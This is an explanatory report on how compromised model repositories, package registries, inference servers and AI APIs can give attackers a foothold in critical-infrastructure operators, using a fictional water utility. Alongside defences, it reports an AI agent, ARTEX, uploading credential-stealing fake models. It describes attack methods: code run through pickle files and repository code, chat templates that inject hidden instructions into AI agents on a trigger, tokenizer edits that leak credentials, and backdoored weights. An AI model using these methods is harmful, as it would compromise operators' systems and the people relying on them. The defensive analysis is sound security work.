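# Compromised model repositories and AI APIs as entry points to critical infrastructure

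## What are model repositories and AI APIs, and how do they connect to critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or government, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. Like other organisations, the operators of these systems download ready-made AI models from public websites, install free software to run them, and send requests over the internet to models hosted by other companies. This brings outside files and services into the operators' computer systems. An attacker who tampers with one of those files, or takes over a service or account, may get a foothold in an operator's network without sending a phishing email.

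How much harm a foothold can do depends largely on where in the network it lies.

### From the pump to the cloud

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as opening valves, starting pumps and tripping circuit breakers. Office IT handles email, invoices and payroll. Unlike an office computer, an OT controller may stay in service for twenty years, and its owner can't simply restart it to install an update.

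Engineers usually draw this arrangement as a stack called the Purdue model, after the university where it originated. Physical equipment sits at the bottom, at level 0, and the business networks sit at the top, at levels 4 and 5. The scheme is older than cloud computing, so cloud services have no level of their own. Operators mostly reach them from the business networks.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) uses this stack to show where AI fits. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The table condenses its examples.

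| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves | The devices supply data for training models or for spotting unusual readings |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate one process automatically | Some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
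| 2: local supervision | Control software and the screens where operators watch one process or line | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for a whole site, including historians, the databases that record sensor readings over time | Models forecast maintenance needs from historian data, or recommend actions to operators |
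| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents streamline workflows; other models search OT and IT data together for faults and threats |

According to the agencies, predictive models, trained on numbers such as temperature or vibration, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. The agencies also strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT. Their examples include both established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI can be used but not how many power stations or waterworks use it.

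On this map, the AI systems most exposed to the internet are also the furthest from the machinery. That distance offers some protection, but the levels are connected. Sending data up from the machinery requires a connection, which an intruder may be able to use to move down toward it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of another risk, that collecting operational data in one place gives attackers material for planning more precise damage to the physical process.

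### What comes with a model

A model repository, or model hub, is a site where people publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the largest. A typical download is a folder of files, which differ a good deal in what they can do to the computer that opens them.

Most of the folder consists of the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A program loads them to run the model. A model with 28 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 56 gigabytes, and nobody can check such a file by reading it. A configuration file describes the model's structure so that the program can arrange the weights correctly. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. A model for sensor readings does not need one, but it often comes with a file used to rescale the readings before the model processes them. Some folders also contain program code,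 because the model's design is too new or unusual for the standard software.

Model weights can be a security risk, as code can, depending on their file format. Serialization turns a program's objects into a file, and deserialization turns the file back into objects. Some formats store only numbers and labels, but others can run code during deserialization. The best known of these is pickle, Python's general serialization format, in which a file can make the loading program call functions. Someone who opens a pickle file to load a model's weights may therefore run a stranger's code without knowing it.

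Repositories also hold datasets, the collections of examples that people use to train and test models. Anyone who trains a model on a public dataset relies on whoever gathered and labelled it, because the model picks up the errors in its examples, including any that someone planted.

Anyone who uses a model relies on its publisher, and on the repository to keep intruders out of the publisher's account and the repository's own servers. Often they also rely on other developers, who adapt or compress a well-known model and publish the result under their own name. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 such derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Derivatives can be more popular than the originals. On Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026, a recent model by the Chinese company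 DeepSeek had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version from another group had 1.38 million. Nothing suggests a problem with that version, but the people who run it are trusting the group that compressed it as well as DeepSeek.

### One very large shop

The same page gave a total of 3,192,960 public models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million at the end of July in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The total has grown by about 80,000 models a month since July, and at that pace it would reach about 3.27 million in late November. 凤凰网 also counts a million datasets and 1.5 million hosted applications on the repository.

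Most of these models have hardly any users. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of Hugging Face's own summer report, 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. An infrastructure operator that wants a general language model will probably choose one that many other people have already opened, so if it has a problem, somebody may have noticed. But an operator that wants a model to predict failures in a particular kind of pump is likely to end up with one of the rarely downloaded ones, and could easily be its first serious user.

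On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the platform and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and every make of hardware. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December the companies still needed clearance from regulators and still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The Justice Department's concern is competition, but the concentration also matters for security because a break-in at a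 site with 200,000 corporate users could reach many organisations at once.

### The software around the model

A model can't run until other software loads it, and most of that software comes from package registries, which are public collections of software libraries. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. Packages depend on other packages, which the installer downloads automatically, so a single command can install code written by dozens of strangers.

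Package developers usually release software through a build pipeline (CI/CD), an automated system that tests, packages and publishes it. The pipeline often holds powerful credentials, including ones that let it publish new versions under the developers' name, so anyone who takes it over can ship a tampered version that looks genuine. Security engineers hope to address this with provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who produced a file, from what source and by what process.

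An organisation that wants to run a model on its own machines installs an inference server, a program that loads the model and answers requests sent over a network. The organisation has to trust the program's developers. It also has to trust its own staff to restrict access correctly, because a server without a login will take requests from anyone who can reach it.

Many organisations skip this work and pay for access to a model through an AI API, a network interface that lets programs send requests to the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way. The customer's program sends each request with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to check that the request is authorised. The customer trusts the provider with whatever is in the request. The provider can't readily tell the customer from a thief who has copied the key, and it bills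 the customer either way. Using or reselling someone else's access to a language model without permission is called LLMjacking.

Organisations that use several AI providers often put an AI gateway in front of them, which is software that routes each request to the right provider and stores the keys for all of them. Programmers then don't need to put keys in their own programs. But the gateway is itself a package downloaded from a registry, so an attacker who compromises that package could get every key it stores.

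### An invented water utility

Ashmere Water is a fictional utility with an ordinary set-up. It pumps drinking water to a mid-sized town. Sensors on the pumps measure vibration, temperature and motor current (level 0), controllers start and stop the pumps (level 1), and operators watch the pumps on screens (level 2). A database called a historian stores the readings (level 3) and sends a copy to the office network every night (level 4).

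Ashmere wants to predict pump failures because they are expensive. One of its engineers downloads a pump-failure model from Hugging Face and sets up an inference server in the office network, which loads the model and runs it on the night's readings. In the morning the maintenance planner gets a list of pumps that need attention. The planner also wants the list in plain sentences, with draft work orders, so the engineer installs an AI gateway package from PyPI, stores an API key in it, and has it call a language model in the cloud.

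CISA and ASD's ACSC work through a similar fictional case, in which an operator wants warning of failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk that they write down for it is a bad forecast, which would lead the operator to replace equipment too early. Ashmere runs that risk too. A model that someone has doctored could pass over a failing pump, and nobody would need to break into anything. But a planner still reads the list and a mechanic still looks at the pump, so the harm would be slow and uncertain. The greater danger comes from everything that the engineer installed in order to get the list. It gives an attacker four routes in:

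1. The model route. An attacker publishes a malicious model, or alters a good one, and code in the file runs on Ashmere's inference server when the server loads it.
2. The package route. The gateway package, or one of the many packages that it depends on, contains an attacker's code, and Ashmere installs it.
3. The server route. An attacker finds the inference server over the network and gets in through a missing login or a flaw in the program.
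4. The key route. An attacker obtains the API key and uses Ashmere's account with the cloud provider.

The first two can begin far from Ashmere, for instance with a break-in at the repository or in the gateway developers' build pipeline. The engineer could follow every rule and still download a bad file. If Ashmere bought a finished product instead, the vendor would do the downloading, and Ashmere would have the same exposure but would see less of it.

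None of the four routes leads directly to a pump. The model, package and server routes put the attacker on a computer in the office network, at level 4. The key route may not involve Ashmere's machines at all, because the key works from anywhere. To interfere with the water supply, an attacker has to get from the office network down to the controllers. Moving from the first compromised machine to others on the same network or cloud is called lateral movement. The main obstacle to it is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part gives no access to another. At Ashmere, the obvious weak spot is the nightly link between the historian and the office.

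### Entry point or tool

In all four routes, the attacker gets in through an AI component. News reports about "AI attacks" on infrastructure often describe attackers who used AI as a tool instead. For example, a criminal might have a language model write a convincing email to Ashmere's accountant, who then gives away a password. AI makes this attack easier, but the criminal gets in with the password, and Ashmere would be just as exposed if it had never downloaded a model. Another criminal might write a malicious model file by hand and upload it. That attack uses no AI as a tool, but it works only on people who download models.

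The two call for different defences, since neither checking model files nor training the accountant protects against both. They are easy to mix up, partly because the same platforms appear in both. For example, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face also hosts models whose makers advertise them for hacking. A single attack can also be both, if an intruder uses an AI agent to break in through a victim's inference server.

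Most incidents can be classified by asking whether the intruder could have got in the same way if the victim had used no AI components. If so, AI was at most the attacker's tool, and the incident is not evidence about the dangers of model repositories or AI APIs, however much the attacker used AI.

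## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

A model is one of the four routes into Ashmere Water because loading it involves more than reading the very long list of numbers that makes up most of it. The program also works out what kind of model it has, fetches any other pieces the model needs and builds the whole thing in memory, following files that a stranger wrote. Model files are therefore "not passive inputs", as *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

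An attacker can run code on the machine that loads a model by using a pickle file, including Python code in the repository or exploiting a flaw in the loading software. The code runs with the permissions of whoever started the program. Other attacks run no code of their own but alter the chat template, the tokenizer or the weights to change what the model receives or produces.

### Pickle files are small programs

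Saving a whole neural network as a Python object is harder than saving a list of numbers, because the object depends on code that defines how it behaves. According to Python's official manual page for *pickle*, a pickle file holds only the code's name, and the program loading the file has to find the code under that name on its own machine.

A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. A small interpreter inside Python follows them in order, using a stack, which is a pile of values that it adds to and takes from at the top. A harmless file works roughly like this:

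1. One instruction names a class, the Python term for the code behind a type of object. The interpreter finds the class among the installed software and puts it on the stack.
2. More instructions put values on the stack, such as the size of a layer.
3. A "reduce" instruction takes the class and the values off the stack, calls the class with those values, and puts the finished object back.
4. A "stop" instruction ends the process, and the program receives whatever is on top of the stack.

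At step 1, the interpreter by default accepts the name of any class or function, including functions a model doesn't need. If the file names the function that passes commands to the operating system, and the next value is a command, step 3 runs that command. The attacker doesn't need a bug, because this is how the format works. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that a file can only refer to functions that already exist on the machine, but this hardly limits the attacker because Python comes with functions that run any text as code.

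The attacker's code runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model makes any predictions. The same file can then load a working model, so the user may notice nothing. At Ashmere, the attacker's code could read any data and passwords that the inference server can read. The advice in Python's manual to "only unpickle data you trust" is hard to follow on a site where most publishers are strangers.

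Software can prevent this attack by restricting the names the interpreter accepts. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, has done so by default since version 2.6. A PyTorch developer who posts as mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that the restricted loader calls only the few classes and functions on an approved list, which are enough to rebuild plain weights. Files that contain whole model objects no longer load unless the user turns the restriction off, which a user in a hurry may well do.

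PyTorch's setting also protects only the files that PyTorch opens. Python programmers commonly use ordinary pickle to save the rescaling file that accompanies a sensor model. Ashmere's engineer could load the pump model's weights safely and then run an attacker's code by opening the rescaling file.

Pickle is still common. In the newest measurement, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

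The 9.3% is the share of popular new repositories with files that could carry an attack, and most such files are probably harmless. The sample leaves out older repositories and the great majority that hardly anyone downloads. An operator looking for a pump model would probably end up with one of the rarely downloaded ones, where pickle could be more or less common.

### What safetensors and GGUF leave out

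Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for finding or calling a function, so the loader can only copy numbers into memory.

GGUF also stores weights as plain data. Publishers mostly use it for quantized models, which store each number in fewer bits to fit on smaller machines. About 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face use GGUF, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Unlike a safetensors file, a GGUF file packs nearly everything needed to run the model into one download.

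Either format removes the pickle problem for the weights. But a program needs more than the weights to run a model, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that sharing only weights shifts the user's trust to the other parts.

| Part of the model | Repository with safetensors weights | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The safetensors file | The GGUF file |
| Description of the model's structure | A separate configuration file | Inside the GGUF file |
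| Tokenizer vocabulary | A separate text file | Inside the GGUF file |
| Chat template, which lays out a conversation for the model | A separate text file, or part of the tokenizer's settings | Inside the GGUF file |
| Python code for an unusual design | Separate Python files | Absent: the program that runs the model must already support the design |

An attacker who can't use the weights file to run code can try any of the other rows.

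### Python code in the repository

When a model's design is too new for the standard software, its repository usually includes the Python code needed to run it, so that users don't each have to write their own. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, runs such code only if the user sets an option named trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library then downloads the Python files, picks out those with certain standard names and runs them while it sets up the model. The code has the same permissions as any other Python program that the user starts. An attacker therefore gets as much access as from a malicious pickle file, and can write normal Python instead of building the attack from pickle's instructions.

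Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 led to many copies and variants. Publishers created fewer than 100 repositories with custom code a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. Many users have therefore had a legitimate reason to turn the option on, and some will have left it on.

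The obvious defence is to leave the setting off and choose models that the library already supports. An operator who needs an unsupported model can read its plain-text Python files and then load only that exact version. Trusting the publisher isn't quite enough, because if an attacker takes over the publisher's account and changes the code, a program that always fetches the latest version will run the new code the next time it downloads the model.

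### Flaws in the loading library

With trust_remote_code off, Transformers should use only its own code. For about six months, a flaw (CVE-2026-4372) allowed a single entry in a model's configuration file to bypass this restriction.

The configuration file is in JSON, a text format that can't call functions, so the danger came from how the library used the text. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* traces the flaw to several design decisions that were harmless separately. The library copied every entry in the file into its own settings, including private settings that outsiders had no reason to change. One private setting selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The library could also download faster attention code from a Hugging Face repository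 if that setting contained the repository's name.

An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration named a second repository that the attacker also controlled. When someone loaded the model normally, the library fetched the Python package from the second repository, ran it, and then finished loading the model without a warning. The library's developers had partly foreseen this. They made the library ignore the public version of the setting when it read a configuration and remove the private version when it wrote one, but the library didn't remove the private version when reading.

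SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto's public disclosure of the flaw to 4 June 2026. Hugging Face had released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, ten days after Pluto's first report, but the release notes mentioned a "security vulnerability" only in passing, among routine fixes. The catalogue entry followed on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, people deciding which updates were urgent had little reason to pick this one. Pluto found that almost three months after the fix, nearly a quarter of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

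The number of machines exposed to the attack is less clear. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, and *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats that figure. But the attack worked only where an optional package called kernels was also present, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that the machines with kernels are the ones worth attacking, because they have graphics processors and often hold cloud credentials. That may be true, but 1.7 million is still the better guide to the number of exposed installations, and even that is probably too high because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto showed that the attack works but named no victims.

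The sources also disagree about which versions had the flaw. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto says the problem began with version 4.56.0 in August 2025 and identifies the code change that introduced it, so its narrower range is probably right. Either way, versions 5.3.0 and later fix the flaw by ignoring the dangerous entries. They also require trust_remote_code for any attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection.

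Other loading software has had similar flaws:

- In April 2025 OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, described how a model file could run code in PyTorch even with the restricted pickle loader on. Ji'an Zhou had found the flaw.
- The same loader had another flaw, which became public in January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it.
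- Keras, another neural network library, has its own supposedly safe file format and a "safe mode" for loading it. Digregorio and colleagues recount how a flaw from early 2025 let a file in that format run code with safe mode on.

The Keras case shows most clearly the limits of relying on file formats, because the attackers got in through the library's procedure for assembling a model, which no format can make safe. Installing updates promptly closes known flaws. To guard against undiscovered ones, Pluto recommends treating every model load as if it ran a stranger's program, and loading models in an isolated process with no production passwords and restricted internet access.

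### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Changing a language model's input can be as useful to an attacker as running code. A chat template turns a conversation into the single sequence of text pieces that the model receives, with special markers between the speakers. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the inference server runs it at every request.

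Fogel and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by adding a few lines to a good GGUF model's template, leaving the weights unchanged, and publishing the result. The added lines checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was there, the template put a hidden instruction at the start of the text, ahead of the operator's instructions.

Across eighteen models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the hidden instruction asked for subtly wrong answers. The researchers measured no loss without the trigger, so a buyer's ordinary tests would find nothing wrong. They also tried the attack on AI agents, models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. In one set of tests, three models carried out the attacker's action in 19%, 61% and 69% of triggered runs, and in less than 1% of runs without the trigger. Filters that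 look for malicious instructions in users' messages or web pages didn't help, because the template adds its text separately and the model treats it as coming from the operator.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness and adds that an attacker can also slip the hidden text in just before the user's own words.

A template can also attack the machine itself if the software running it doesn't limit what the template can do. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run any Python code, even though GGUF files don't use pickle. The developers fixed the flaw by running templates in a sandbox that blocks dangerous functions. The sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding hidden instructions, because templates are meant to insert text.

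The better defence here is for an operator to extract the template from the download and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work across a whole repository, because many people change templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. That objection is much weaker for a single operator with a handful of models. Many files also share the same template. In April 2026 the researchers counted 3,130 different templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face.

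### One changed word in a tokenizer

A tokenizer cuts incoming text into numbered pieces and turns the numbers that the model produces back into text. NVIDIA notes that the list matching numbers to pieces of text is an ordinary text file, which people can read and edit without special tools. In Hugging Face repositories, this file is called tokenizer.json.

On 11 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer showed what an attacker can do by changing a single entry in a model's tokenizer, which converts the numbers the model chooses into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes attacks on Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft. The model still chooses the same numbers, but one of them now stands for different text. One change routed every web address the model wrote through the attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deleted a file.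 A third added a hidden second command to every tool request, sending the machine's stored passwords and keys to the attacker.

This attack takes effect whenever the model produces the altered piece of text, with no trigger phrase needed. Divyanshu found that it works with weights in safetensors, GGUF or ONNX, another common format. It also survives fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, because fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. Anyone who builds on a tampered model would unknowingly pass the change on.

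The demonstrations don't include success rates, and the worst of them depend on a program that carries out the model's output without human approval. A person who reads the output first might notice a strange web address or an unexpected command. The fix is again to compare the file with the original developer's copy, or to have the publisher sign the whole package so that a change to any file can be detected.

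Ashmere's present set-up has little exposure to these two attacks, because the pump model has neither a chat template nor a tokenizer and the language model runs at a cloud provider. If Ashmere replaced the cloud service with a language model it ran itself, perhaps to keep its data in-house, it would have to check that model's chat template and tokenizer.

### Weights with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also train the bad behaviour into the weights, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase or pattern. Fogel and colleagues list several ways to create such a backdoor: planting examples in the training data, changing the weights directly, or fine-tuning a finished model. They cite a study by Hubinger and colleagues that trained models whose hidden behaviour survived later safety training. Another study they cite used fine-tuning to make a model act as if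 an attacker's instruction preceded its input whenever the trigger appeared. The effect is much the same as with a doctored template, but the backdoor is harder to spot because it is stored in billions of numbers rather than in readable text.

Planting a backdoor takes more work than editing a text file, but an attacker doesn't have to break into the original developer's systems. Anyone can download a model, fine-tune it and publish the result. People have published well over a hundred thousand Qwen derivatives this way for ordinary reasons.

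A backdoor in a model's weights gives the attacker some control over the model's answers, but it runs no code on the machine that loads the model. The damage depends on what people or programs do with those answers. Switching off trust_remote_code doesn't remove the backdoor, and neither does using a safetensors file, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers in the right places.

Comparing files helps if an attacker has altered a well-known model and passed it off as the original, but not if the publisher trained the backdoor in from the start. The remaining option is testing, which reveals the backdoor only if the tests happen to include the trigger. Suppose someone had trained Ashmere's pump model to ignore one unusual pattern of vibration. The engineer could run the model on the utility's records of past breakdowns, but would find the problem only if one of those pumps had vibrated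 that way before it failed.

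## How do malicious models reach the people who download them?

A doctored model can do no harm until someone downloads it, and most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users. In the campaigns researchers reported in 2026, attackers mostly got around this by opening new accounts and imitating something people already wanted. Researchers have also shown that an attacker could take over the name of a publisher who has left the site, which would reach people who aren't looking for a new model.

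### Fakes of popular models

In May 2026, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, published as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main change was an instruction to run a script.

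The script printed fake training messages to look like an ordinary loading program. It also fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. The attacker could therefore change the command later without touching the repository. On Windows, the command installed an infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and remote-access keys. A safer file format for the weights would not have helped, because the user ran the attacker's program directly.

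The fake showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of them also followed a second account. On 24 April, that account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script, under names borrowed from Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. Most of the fake's apparent users probably didn't exist, so its download and like counts were not evidence that it was safe.

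*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's report on a campaign that began in September 2026 and targeted people who run their own servers. Attackers used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories presented as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. They hoped to attract owners of machines with graphics processors, who might well try a tiny model before loading a large one. The most downloaded repository contained no model. If the user had switched on trust_remote_code, its Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The code disguised the program as a normal part of Linux and removed any rival mining programs it found. Some versions also let the attacker control the machine remotely.

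Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model repository, removed the accounts behind the first wave. A few days later 19 more repositories appeared.

On 24 November the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing malicious models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent, called ARTEX, uploaded a fake version of Llama, Meta's language model, with code that stole passwords and keys from any server that loaded it and sent them to a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning about it. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

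The attacker in this campaign used AI both as a tool and as the entry point. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Only two were fake models meant for other people, and the agent used the other eleven to run tests and store stolen data.

### Models that only strangers publish

Checking that a model comes from its original developer works against most look-alikes, but it doesn't help someone who wants a model that the developer doesn't offer. "Uncensored" models, from which someone has removed the safety restrictions, are a common example, and their users are accustomed to downloading from strangers. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or something similar in July 2026.

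On 26 November, working for the security project Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, most of them advertised as uncensored (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Two came from the account Mir2k and three from timdedid.

Mir2k's models had a Windows program hidden at the end of the GGUF file, after the weights, where loading software doesn't look. (A safetensors loader would have refused such a file.) The program gave the attacker control of the computer, but it couldn't start by itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the order of events:

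1. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected companies to release soon.
2. It uploaded working models to the other two, with the hidden program already inside but with clean chat templates.
3. On 26 November it changed both templates. From then on the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user pasted it into Windows.

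An operator who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it.

The timdedid models used the kind of triggered chat template that Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. A common phrase triggered a hidden instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün believes that no earlier public report had described Mir2k's combination of a hidden program and a template switched on days later.

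### Taking over a deleted publisher's name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and the model's name, as in Author/ModelName. Many programs download whatever they find under that label. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. It calls the resulting attack "model namespace reuse". Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* (2025) summarised the finding in September 2025.

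Suppose that a small firm called Tidewell published the pump-failure model that Ashmere Water uses, and that Ashmere's server fetches the model by name whenever it restarts. There are two ways for this to go wrong:

- Tidewell deletes its account. The server can no longer find the model and reports an error. An attacker then registers the name Tidewell and uploads a malicious model under the old label, and the server starts working again.
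- A larger company buys Tidewell and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old label to the new one, so Ashmere notices nothing. Later the new owner deletes the old account and an attacker registers it. The redirection stops, the server receives the attacker's model, and Ashmere still notices nothing.

The second case is worse because no error prompts anyone to look.

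Unit 42 tested the attack on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers pick a Hugging Face model from a list and run it on Google's machines. The researchers found that Google had marked some of the listed models as verified even though their publishers no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model that would connect back to their own server, and had Vertex AI run it. This gave them access, with limited permissions, to the closed-off environment where the model ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained whatever permissions the machine running the model had. That gave them a starting point inside a customer's cloud account.

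Unit 42's researchers removed the malicious code afterwards. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked every day for models whose publishers have gone, and it blocks customers from deploying them. That protects Vertex AI's customers but not other people who fetch a model by name. The researchers found reusable model names in thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, and on Kaggle, a Google-owned site that passes on models from Hugging Face.

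The researchers demonstrated this attack only on their own accounts, and none of the 2026 campaigns described here relied on it. It fails against a program that requests one exact version of a model, because the attacker's upload would have a different version identifier. The risk is highest for old systems that still work but that nobody has looked at for years, including a fair amount of the software at water utilities.

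### Add-ons for AI agents

Users can extend an AI agent with add-ons, much as they can a browser. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, these add-ons are called skills. Users share them on a public site, ClawHub.

In early February 2026, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 of them (12%) were malicious. According to The Hacker News (2026), they looked like ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or video summarisers. For 335 of them, the supposed prerequisite software was an infostealer for Apple computers. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Koi's researchers, who attribute the 335 to "what appears to be a single campaign". Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January, less than a week before the audit. The 12% therefore mostly reflects how much one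 group could upload in a few days. OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills.

Other companies have published different counts. According to a later Unit 42 report on agent skills, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the site's first weeks were malicious. In May, VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reported that Acronis had found 575 malicious skills from 13 developer accounts. These numbers can't show whether the problem is growing, because the companies looked at different sets of skills at different times. They also don't show how many people installed a malicious skill.

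Unit 42 explains that nothing separates an installed skill from the agent that uses it, so a malicious one can act through the agent's logins and reach its files, command line and stored passwords. If Ashmere's planner used an agent to write and file work orders, a malicious skill could read and alter everything in the maintenance system that the agent could.

### Copies and derivatives

Copies of a malicious model can stay online after its repository is deleted. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that all five of Malspark's models were gone from Hugging Face by 29 November. But an identical copy of one of them was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. When Hugging Face blocked the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models, a copy from another account also stayed online for at least a while.

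Other people's software can also keep a bad model in circulation by referring to it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) named in 5,040 projects. They also found references to flagged models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face.

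The most widely used of these models, apart from test models, classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, although Protect AI had flagged it for a pickle file that could run code. Nguyen and colleagues traced it to 449 GitHub projects and 82 hosted applications. Five of the projects also published ready-to-run software packages that included the model, so people could install it without visiting Hugging Face. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

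A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, though. One of the flagged models, a tiny test file from Hugging Face's own developers, appears in 350 projects. A project may also name a model that no one loads anymore. The study gives good evidence that warnings fail to reach the people who use a model, but it doesn't show how many of those people attackers have harmed.

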